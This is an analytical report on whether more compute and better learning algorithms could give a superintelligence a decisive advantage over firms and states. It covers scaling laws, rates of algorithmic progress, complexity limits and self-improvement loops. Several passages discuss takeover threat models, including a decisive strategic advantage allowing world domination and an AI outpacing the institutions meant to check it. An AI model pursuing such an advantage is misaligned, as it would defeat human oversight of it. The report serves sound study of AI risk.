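# Does scaling compute and improving learning algorithms give a superintelligence a decisive advantage over human institutions?

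## The question, and why organisations are the comparison

In writing about AI safety, a superintelligence is a system that would far exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all domains that matter. Most of the worry about such systems comes from a program's ability to run on more hardware and to help rewrite the methods that produced it, neither of which a person can do. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) called the feared result an "intelligence explosion", a chain of events in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than "biological humanity as a whole".

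Humanity does most of its difficult work through firms, states and laboratories, which already outperform any single person. They also own computers and spend money on improving their methods. An AI that beat every individual scientist might still lose to a large laboratory. So the useful comparison is with a human institution, meaning an organised group of people together with the computers and software it uses. The question is whether more hardware and better training methods would make an AI so much more capable than these institutions that they could no longer check it.

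### Benthall's argument and the replies

Sebastian Benthall (2012), in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, accepted the logic of the intelligence explosion but argued that something very like it was already under way in organisations. Organisations have preferences, or at least economists model them that way, and they are good at getting what they prefer. Any organisation that can raise money can make itself smarter by buying computers and funding AI research. Benthall concluded that the world already held many superhuman intelligences competing for computing resources, and that people should worry more about those.

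Luke Muehlhauser had already told Benthall in conversation why he disagreed. For Muehlhauser, a superhuman intelligence had to match or beat people at just about every skill they use to reach their goals, and no company is the best at music, theorem proving and AI research all at once. Companies also rely on human brains, which are limited by the size of the skull, while an AI's hardware could fill a warehouse. Benthall replied that musical ability is irrelevant if a company doesn't need it for its goals, and that many companies already have warehouses of computers. When a critic objected that general intelligence means being able to learn new skills, Benthall answered that an organisation in need of a flute player hires one. This is a fair point about the range of skills an organisation can acquire, but hiring only raises its ability in each skill to the level of the best person available.

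The stronger replies were about how organisations improve. A company can change its staff and reporting lines, but it can't edit or copy the minds of its employees. If it needs two engineers who understand a body of code, it has to train both, and the second takes about as long as the first. Benthall answered by pointing to software companies whose developers maintain the tools they work with, so that each improvement to the tools speeds up the next. His critics accepted that this was a feedback loop but disputed its strength.

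Their argument depends on the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If that number is 0.9, a hundred improvements lead to ninety more, those ninety lead to eighty-one, and the total levels off at a thousand. If it is 1.1, the hundred lead to 110, then 121, and the fiftieth round alone brings more than eleven thousand. A commenter thought the number was well below 1 for companies and might be above 1 for a self-improving AI, but nobody in the thread measured either figure. A defender of organisations pointed out that the whole economy has grown exponentially for a long time, if only by a few per cent a year.

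The other weak spot was communication, because people in an organisation exchange ideas at the pace of speech and typing. This led one critic to say that organisations mostly "do more, not better". Benthall thought this ignored how much of the work now passes through machines, as when a pharmacy chain mines its loyalty-card records to set prices and choose stock, which no individual could do. The critic replied that such analysis is only as good as its algorithms, and that once these reach human level the company simply has an AI.

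The commenter gwern brought in some data, a study by Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West of more than 23,000 publicly traded companies, in which profit per employee shrank as the number of employees grew. I don't think — 

and a commenter in the thread made much the same point — that this tells us a great deal about intelligence. A clever person who runs a business alone and then hires a delivery driver will probably see profit per head fall, and the business hasn't become any more stupid. Gwern also conceded that diminishing returns are compatible with enormous growth, since humanity has faced them for centuries and has still left hunter-gatherers far behind. (The thread also argued about whether large computer systems suffer the same losses as they grow, which is an engineering question.)

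By the end, the two sides agreed that organisations do improve themselves, including their hardware and software. The remaining question, in Benthall's words, was "whether organizational cognitive enhancement is bounded significantly below that of an AI".

### Speed, numbers and quality

"Smarter than an organisation" can mean several things, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated them in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5* sets out his three forms:

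- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. It might write an operating system in a minute.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together, and it improves when someone adds more minds or organises them better. A vast network of human-level programs, each designing one part of a machine, would be an example.
- A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, however long they take. Bostrom's analogy is the gap between people and other animals.

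According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, corporations come closest to collective superintelligence, although Bostrom reserves that term for systems far more powerful than any present human group. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because that work can be split into tasks that individual people can do. It can't play great chess at one second per move. On this view, ten thousand average physicists in Einstein's place would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

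Experiments on small groups fit this picture fairly well. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects several. In a 1932 study by Shaw, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did, and on the hardest problems other members caught a person's wrong suggestions more often than the person did. Thorndike found in 1938 that groups beat individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. In 1952 Taylor and Faust had people play a version of twenty questions, and groups of four did no better than pairs. These experiments used tiny groups and short puzzles, so they are weak evidence about a firm with 100,000 staff, but they suggest that adding people helps more with checking and covering more possibilities than with invention.

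In a simple model of group problem-solving, each tenfold increase in staff improves the result by less than the one before. The model assumes that each of *n* people independently proposes a solution, that the quality of proposals follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the group always picks the best one. With ten people, the best proposal is expected to be about 1.5σ above the mean. With a hundred it is 2.5σ above, and with a thousand 3.2σ. The model overstates how well real groups do, because colleagues share training and blind spots and may fail to recognise the best idea.

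A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* compared four lists of important advances and estimated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the organisation of science, which he said can't absorb most of what it produces. Others thought that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries, and a researcher who had worked on graphene said each publishable experiment there became far more complicated than the last. Both explanations fit the estimated decline, but if the cause is that the problems got harder, an AI would face those harder problems too.

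In a reply to the AISafety.info article, a reader disputed the idea that adding more minds can't produce a better one, arguing that many human-level minds might emulate a greater mind if they were organised cleverly enough. Nothing rules this out in principle, though no company has yet done it.

### Qualitative edge and decisive advantage

In this report, a qualitative edge is the ability to do tasks that an institution could not do in any practical time by adding more staff like those it already has. A task that would take a ministry four hundred years counts. Speed alone can therefore produce a qualitative edge on work whose steps must be done in order, because extra staff can't start a step until the previous one is finished.

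Corporations clearly fail a stricter standard. A commenter on the AI Impacts article called an agent "instrumentally efficient" if no human could point to a better way of reaching its goals. Strong chess programs come close to this for an ordinary player, who should assume that a program's strange move is good. By contrast, a company's share price often jumps when it fires a chief executive whom outsiders had long considered a mistake. AI Impacts answered that efficiency is relative, and that a company can still be efficient compared with some weaker observer. The relative version is the right one for the present question, because institutions would find it very hard to check a system whose mistakes none of them could spot.

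"Decisive advantage" is short for Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage". In *Superintelligence 7*, a participant in the reading group run by Katja Grace (2014) quoted its definition as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Whoever held such an advantage would be so far ahead that no other power or coalition could stop them.

Superintelligence and a decisive advantage can exist without each other. An AI might prove theorems that no university could, yet have no means of stopping an army. A human institution might also gain a decisive advantage from a new weapon, without any superintelligence. The participants argued about whether the United States had such an advantage in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. One thought it could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities immediately. Another doubted this, because the Soviet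 Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry.

### Compute and training

Claims about AI growth use a few technical terms. A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. Developers usually then have the model practise tasks, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Inference means running the finished model.

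Compute is the amount of calculation used, and the unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. As a rule of thumb, inference in a standard model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and training takes about 6. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would need about 475 years for this. Ten thousand such chips would need 17 days, if the work divided perfectly among them.

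The same arithmetic partly supports the complaint that people can't be copied. A developer pays to train a model once, while a firm has to pay the full cost of training each additional expert. After training, the developer can load the same parameters onto as many machines as it can afford, and each copy starts with everything the original learned.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. If a laboratory uses ten times as many FLOP and its new method needs only a quarter of the compute, its effective compute has grown fortyfold.

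### Which institutions?

Benthall counted an organisation's computers as part of the organisation. That seems right, but it implies, awkwardly, that a laboratory running a superintelligence is itself a superintelligent institution. Asking whether AI would surpass institutions therefore makes little sense until one says what AI the institutions have, and the question covers two separate comparisons.

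One comparison is between an AI and institutions without comparable AI. Here every difference between software and staff favours the AI, including its speed, the ability to copy it and its freedom to edit its own methods. Most of the vivid arguments for a decisive advantage rest on this comparison, often implicitly.

The other sets an AI against institutions that use comparable AI. Much of the software advantage then cancels out, and the remaining differences are who has more compute, who had the capability first, and how much the need for human approval slows the institution down. A participant in Benthall's thread argued that organisations would keep winning for some time because they can combine the strengths of people and machines. He expected this to last until machines could do practically every job better. His argument assumes that institutions can trust the AI they rely on, which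 is a large assumption if that AI shares the aims of the system they are trying to check.

How long the world spends in the first situation before it reaches the second depends on the pace of change. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this point in the discussion of Grace's post. He wrote that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the world of 2014, because that world was completely unprepared. But he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible, so he thought a decisive advantage would need a rapid and unexpected jump in capability.

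## What added hardware and better algorithms buy

A sudden jump in capability would be easier to imagine if capability rose sharply with something a developer could add quickly. Hardware is the obvious candidate, and researchers have measured its effect closely. In pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, extra compute brings steady improvement, but each gain takes a fairly large amount of it.

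### Compute and prediction

Loss is the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text. It is the average of −ln p over the tokens in a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every such token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

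L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the finished model's loss, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in its training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict language perfectly. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from too small a model, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from too little text. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The formula became known as the Chinchilla law, after a 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained to test its conclusions.

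The published constants were inaccurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper by reading the colour of each dot. The original fit matched these points poorly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Its error margins were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The new fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

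Training takes about C = 6ND FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. The corrected constants favour roughly 20 tokens per parameter, with N and D both growing at close to the square root of C. If the developer always chooses the best split, the reducible loss (L − E) is proportional to

C^(−ab/(a+b)) = C^(−0.178).

Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.178), or 0.66, cutting it by about a third. Halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute.

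Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.92 for a model trained with ten times the compute. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the right token would rise from 13.9 to 14.6 per cent. That seems a poor return on ten times the money, although the average leaves out a lot, as explained below.

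More recent work has mostly tried to make such forecasts more reliable. When every test run has the same number of tokens per parameter, N and D rise together and a fit can't separate their effects on the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that, for models trained on Wikipedia text, runs with a fixed ratio gave an estimate of 4.26 million for the constant A, while runs with varied ratios gave 239. *Skaling* (2026) changes the formula so that model size and quantity of data interact. When fitted to a restricted set of runs, the new formula predicted runs far outside that set with about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's error. When fitted to the full set, it was only slightly better at that distance.

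If ten times the compute removes a third of a model's reducible loss, a larger model can disappoint people even though the scaling law holds. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalled that by late 2024 headlines said scaling was dead, and that many people found GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointing. The scaling law also covers only one of the ways a developer can use compute.

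### Practice and longer thinking

After pretraining, developers have a model practise tasks, a stage called reinforcement learning. This stage used to be small. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 3.75 per cent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for R1-Zero, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

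Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of chip that does this work) looking for a law. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. With the symbols renamed to avoid a clash with the Chinchilla law, their formula is

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ˢ).

R is the share of attempts at unseen problems that succeed after the model has trained with compute C, and R₀ is the share before training. R_max is a ceiling that R approaches but doesn't pass. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and s sets how steeply the curve rises. If s is 1, training with ten times C_mid gives 91 per cent of the possible gain, and a hundred times gives 99 per cent, so compute beyond that adds almost nothing.

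The ceiling depends on the method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Many other popular adjustments changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling but left its height roughly the same. Some methods that performed better with little compute had lower ceilings and performed worse with a lot. For the best combination, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours accurately predicted the results up to 100,000. These results are for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, though a larger model reached a higher ceiling.

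Researchers still dispute whether this practice creates abilities or only makes existing ones more dependable. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared models before and after training on 48,000 mathematics problems. They recorded Pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and Pass@1024, the share it solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. Most often, training raised Pass@1 and lowered Pass@1024, so the trained model was more reliable but solved fewer of the problems when given many attempts. BoxNet, a task on which the original model rarely succeeded, was an exception. For one of the models, training raised Pass@1 on BoxNet from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and Pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent.

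Cheng and colleagues also sorted one model's solutions by strategy. Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that never appeared in 16 answers from the original model. This is weak evidence that training created new strategies, because a strategy that the original model uses once in a hundred attempts would be missing from 16 answers about 85 per cent of the time. Their theory explains the results without new strategies, since making a rare strategy common can be enough for a model to start solving a problem. The models had 12 and 14 billion parameters and were trained fairly briefly, so much longer training at the frontier could give different results. Cheng and colleagues also found that curves fitted early in training predicted later performance well for some subjects and badly for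 others, which makes the forecasts of Khatri and colleagues look less general.

Developers can also use compute at inference, most simply by letting the model attempt a task repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 per cent, a hundred attempts give a 63 per cent chance.

The BoxNet figures show the limits of repeated attempts. If the original model had had a 3.8 per cent chance on every problem, 1,024 attempts would have solved practically all of them. It solved 34 per cent, so its chance per attempt must have been well below one per cent on most problems. Extra attempts, like extra staff in the simple model of group problem-solving, therefore help when one of them is fairly likely to find the answer, and somebody still has to recognise it.

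The other way is to let the model write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. On several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), accuracy rises by about the same amount each time the number of tokens doubles, so steady gains need exponentially more tokens. Still, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as they would have with a tenfold increase in efficiency.

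### From lower loss to new abilities

A model can gain new abilities while its loss falls by only a few hundredths, partly because small errors compound over long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and fails when any step goes wrong, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99 per cent it finishes 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it finishes 90 per cent of the time. Anyone who measured only completed tasks would see the ability appear suddenly.

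A small improvement in average loss can also hide a large improvement on a few important tokens. Most tokens are easy to predict, such as the end of a common phrase, but a few are hard, such as the result of a calculation. In the Chinchilla example, ten times the compute lowered the average loss by about 0.053. If that improvement came entirely from one token in a hundred, the model's probability for those tokens would rise about 200-fold. Real improvements are spread across more tokens than this.

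Benchmarks have the same property, which makes any one of them a bad ruler. A benchmark registers nothing while its questions are too hard and nothing again once they are too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks to get round this. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

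score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Fitting this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks put them all on one scale, and the same method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date.

On this scale the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The rate roughly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Epoch's published index uses different units, in which GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. *GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, September 2026) reports a score of 167 for OpenAI's newer model. That gain is fast, but it is about the pace Epoch had measured since 2024.

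The index leans towards mathematics and reasoning, some of its benchmarks contain wrong answers that cap the possible score, and a single number can't show that one company's models are better at coding and worse with images. Ho and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect a sudden acceleration. In simulated data it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it falsely detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that contained none.

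METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a more intuitive unit, the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores closely tracked the logarithm of METR's horizons (R² = 0.85). By their conversion, a year's progress of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so it doubles about every four months. This measure is also reaching its limit. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 16 hours.

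None of this shows a qualitative edge over institutions. Time horizons are measured on tasks that people have done, and a firm with a thousand skilled people can easily do a job that takes one of them 16 hours. Most benchmark questions, even those in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, have answers that somebody has already worked out. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of that tier. That would be an astonishing result for any individual, but a well-chosen team of mathematicians had written the problems and knew the solutions. Better evidence would come from tasks that organised groups have worked hard on and failed to complete, or from sequential work that an AI finishes in a week and that no number of people could finish in a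 decade.

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance and estimating how quickly the compute needed to reach it has fallen. Training old and new models side by side is expensive at large scale, so most researchers infer the gains from published models, often without knowing exactly how much compute was used to train them.

For some years the standard estimate of algorithmic progress was about 3 times a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier study led by Anson Ho, which covered pretraining between 2012 and 2023. The 95 per cent interval was wide, from 1.5 to 64 times. The study's statistical model also assumed that every laboratory's methods were equally good at any given date, which they obviously weren't. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could badly bias the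 result, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

Ho and colleagues produced a newer figure from their capability scale. They first estimated how much capability rises with compute when the method stays the same. For this they used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each of which comes in several sizes trained in the same way. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by 1. The best models improved by 0.297 units a year more than their extra compute could explain. The yearly gain in efficiency is then

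e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on which models set the baseline. It is a factor of 4 a year using LLaMA 2 alone and 20 using LLaMA 3.1 alone. LLaMA 3.1 gained less from added compute, so more of the progress is attributed to algorithms. Across all three baselines, the plausible range was a factor of 1 to 50 a year.

A much higher estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a series of benchmark scores and, for each, draws a line through the models that set a new record for reaching it with the least compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line and 60 in a weighted average. The author expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with a range from 2 to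 200. Each line passes through only a few models, so it can give an absurd rate. About a month after Grok 4's release, GPT-5 matched it with roughly a fifth of the compute, which is an annual rate of 5¹², or 244 million. Newer models may also do well partly because their developers trained them with the benchmarks in mind.

Unlike the other two, MIRI measured catch-up progress, which is the fall in the resources needed to reach a capability that somebody already has. This is easier than extending the frontier. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. The large model has to exist first, so distillation does little to help the leading developer extend the frontier.

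The rate of algorithmic progress matters a good deal for a decisive advantage because rapid progress helps followers catch up. A rival with a hundredth of the leader's compute could reproduce today's best model in about 20 months if algorithmic efficiency improves 16-fold a year, but would need more than four years if it improves threefold. The leader will also have advanced by then. Still, if the higher estimates are right, a lead that depends on a particular level of capability won't last long unless the leader can use it to stop others from catching up.

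Epoch AI's best guess is that software progress across all of training amounts to a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. Other estimates agree on a factor of 3 or 4 a year. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, this agreement is a coincidence, because some of those figures describe the cost of training a model and another describes the cost of running one.

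GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, even though they appeared almost six years apart and an efficiency gain of 10 times a year would make the later one about a million times more efficient. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that what is counted as algorithmic progress came mainly from developers getting better at choosing and producing text to train on.

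In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, Patel and Han compared the gains from newer text with those from newer training recipes. They took a public recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text made training 12 times more efficient, and the newest recipe made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together they made it about 15 times more efficient over the six years, or 1.57 times per year, compared with the 44 times expected from multiplying the two separate gains.

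Large models probably depend less on carefully chosen text, since they have room to absorb useless material along with the useful. Patel and Han also thought that the main value of newer recipes may have been to make very large training runs possible. Neither effect would show up in an experiment of this size. But if their result carries over to larger models, better text is partly a one-off gain. Developers can improve how they filter the same web pages only up to a point, after which progress requires new sources or model-written text.

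### Gains that appear only at scale

Effective compute works well as a measure only if a better method saves everyone the same proportion of compute. If it saves a small laboratory half its compute and a very large one 99 per cent, no single figure for algorithmic efficiency describes both.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* considered this possibility and set it aside, because allowing the exponents of the scaling law to change over time hardly improved the fit to the data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, came to a different conclusion by experiment. To find the source of a supposed 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, they removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. They also overlapped, so the measured gain from all of them together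 was a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the individual gains.

The missing progress seemed to come from replacing LSTMs with transformers. LSTMs, which many language models used before 2017, read a text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. Transformers let each token draw directly on the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes and found that the transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the trend to the larger training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352.

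All the improvements together could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or a factor of 2.1 a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from the move to transformers and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text. Both yield larger gains for developers with more compute.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the older model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a series of models that all use the same modern design, each trained with more compute than the last. Compared with an LSTM, their efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year, because the modern design's advantage over the LSTM increases with compute. A laboratory using this comparison could report rapid algorithmic progress for years without inventing anything. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same models are always twice as efficient,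 so their measured efficiency does not grow.

The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the claims about 2023 extend the curves across several orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent far less effort on tuning LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Epoch AI found the argument persuasive but incomplete, since capabilities had recently kept improving without much growth in training compute, and better data seemed a likelier explanation. Some important gains do seem to depend on scale, but nobody knows what share of the gains at the frontier they make up.

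Better algorithms may be a poor substitute for hardware. In the usual model, capability is algorithmic quality multiplied by training compute, so improving either one can raise capability without limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to exploit them, and any further improvement has no effect until more chips arrive. A University of Chicago team, writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, also found that developers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest past advances. This need would hold back an AI looking for better algorithms by itself, just as it holds back human researchers.

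When the gains from a better algorithm depend on scale, whoever owns the most chips benefits most from it, even if it is published. At present those owners are human institutions, namely a few companies and the states in which they operate.

### Problems that stay hard

A more fundamental objection is that some problems may have no efficient algorithm. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard, and so are many versions of scheduling, packing and circuit design. Nobody has proved that efficient algorithms for these problems don't exist, but most specialists believe they don't. If they are right, a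 superintelligence couldn't find one, however much it improved its algorithms.

Exponential difficulty appears to severely limit what added compute can achieve. Suppose the best exact method for planning a project with *n* parts takes 2ⁿ steps. A thousand times more compute raises the largest manageable project by only about 10 parts, and a trillion times more raises it by about 40. If an institution could plan 60 parts exactly, a rival with a trillion times more compute could plan about 100, which is a useful but limited advantage.

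However, NP-hardness describes the worst case, and real problems often have structure that good methods can exploit. Programs that check whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true at once routinely solve industrial problems with hundreds of thousands of variables, although they fail on some much smaller ones. People also don't usually need the perfect answer. For the shortest-route problem with ordinary distances, a method from the 1970s guarantees a route at most 50 per cent longer than the best one, and practical heuristics (rules of thumb without a guarantee) usually come within a few per cent. But for some problems, such as finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another, even finding a rough approximation is NP-hard.

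People also get around hard problems by changing them. A commenter on *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* said that very large databases can't run some searches that small ones can, because nobody knows how to spread those searches over many machines. Programmers find another way to provide the feature. Much of engineering is like this, and a more capable system would presumably be better at it.

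The objection is strongest where the defender gets to choose the problem, because a weaker institution can then hold off a much more powerful adversary with little extra computation. For example, adding 40 bits to an encryption key cancels out a trillionfold increase in an attacker's compute, as long as the attacker can do no better than try every key. However, encryption relies on problems that are hard in typical cases, which is a different requirement from NP-hardness, and a cleverer attack might avoid most of the search.

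Elsewhere, hard problems limit both sides. An AI can beat a ministry with imperfect plans as long as they are better than the ministry's, and nobody thinks ministries' plans are already as good as computation allows. We can't use complexity theory to determine how much better the best possible methods are than the ones people use now.

### The estimate of twelve orders of magnitude

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) concludes that better software could raise the effective compute for training AI systems by about 12 orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion, with no new chips. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published it as a rough research note.

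Forethought estimates that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10²⁴ FLOP of learning in a lifetime. It assumed that GPT-6, then a future model, would need 10²⁹ FLOP of training. If each unit of GPT-6's computation were as useful as one in the brain, people would learn 100,000 times more efficiently than the model, so learning efficiency could improve by at least 5 orders of magnitude.

Forethought then argued that the brain is far from the limit. People spend little of their lives in focused study, the material they learn from could be much better, and evolution built brains under tight biological constraints. Forethought used an estimate of 4 to 10 further orders of magnitude, based on work by Davidson and Houlden. This brings the total to between 9 and 15, with a midpoint of 12.

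Several of these steps are uncertain. Forethought got its figure for GPT-6 by assuming that the growth in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would repeat. A million chips of the kind used in the earlier example, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, would need about eight years to perform 10²⁹ FLOP. If a system of comparable ability needed only 10²⁷ FLOP, the gap to the brain would shrink to 3 orders of magnitude and the total to 10.

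The comparison with a lifetime's learning also leaves out evolution. A newborn's brain already has a structure that natural selection shaped over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a language model starts from random numbers, so some of what looks like efficient learning may be inherited. This makes the brain a less certain guide to what a better learning algorithm could achieve, though it doesn't prove that the gap is smaller, because a developer might be able to build in a similar head start.

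The additional 4 to 10 orders of magnitude are the least certain part of the estimate. The two ends of that range differ by a factor of a million, and no experiment has shown how much faster an ideal student with ideal material would learn. If the value of an algorithm depends on the scale at which a developer uses it, as the results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest, then "12 orders of magnitude" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how much physical compute is available.

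Even if the figure of 12 orders of magnitude is right, the time needed to get there depends on the growth rate. If effective compute tripled every year, it would take 25 years, and if it grew tenfold every year, it would take 12. More effective compute also doesn't translate directly into ability. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a trillion times more of it would remove over 99 per cent of the reducible loss, leaving a model that predicts ordinary text almost as well as anything could. Whether such a model could run a war or cure a disease would depend partly on what it had learned besides predicting text.

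Much of that learning would need data that doesn't exist yet. One worry is that an AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which might take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that such shortages would slow progress. It looks hard for one that would stop progress from accelerating, but finds no convincing candidate.

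## Whether a system that refines its own training speeds up

Progress accelerates when each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. AI research might work like this, because the better models it produces can do some of the research. But each improvement also uses up one of the easier ideas, leaving harder problems, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

### One round of the loop

A round starts when someone proposes a change, such as a new way of filtering training text. A researcher codes the change and tests it on small models, because a full training run is too expensive to use as a trial. Changes that pass go on to larger tests, since some gains shrink or disappear at scale. The laboratory uses the changes that pass those tests in its next big training run, checks the finished model and gives it to its staff, who use it to propose and program the next set of changes.

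AI can help at every stage, though not equally. It can write in minutes code that would take a person a day, but the test still has to run on the same chips. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on a language model, was an early success. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that it found algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. About seventy gains of that size would halve the training time.

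Only part of what a better model could add to research survives the whole development process, a distinction Burtsev (2026) draws in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. If a model has a hundred good ideas and the laboratory can test ten, most of the benefit is lost.

Forethought calls this the software loop. It also describes a loop in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots manufacture more of them. Chip factories take years to build, so the argument about a sudden acceleration mostly concerns software that improves while the number of chips stays fixed.

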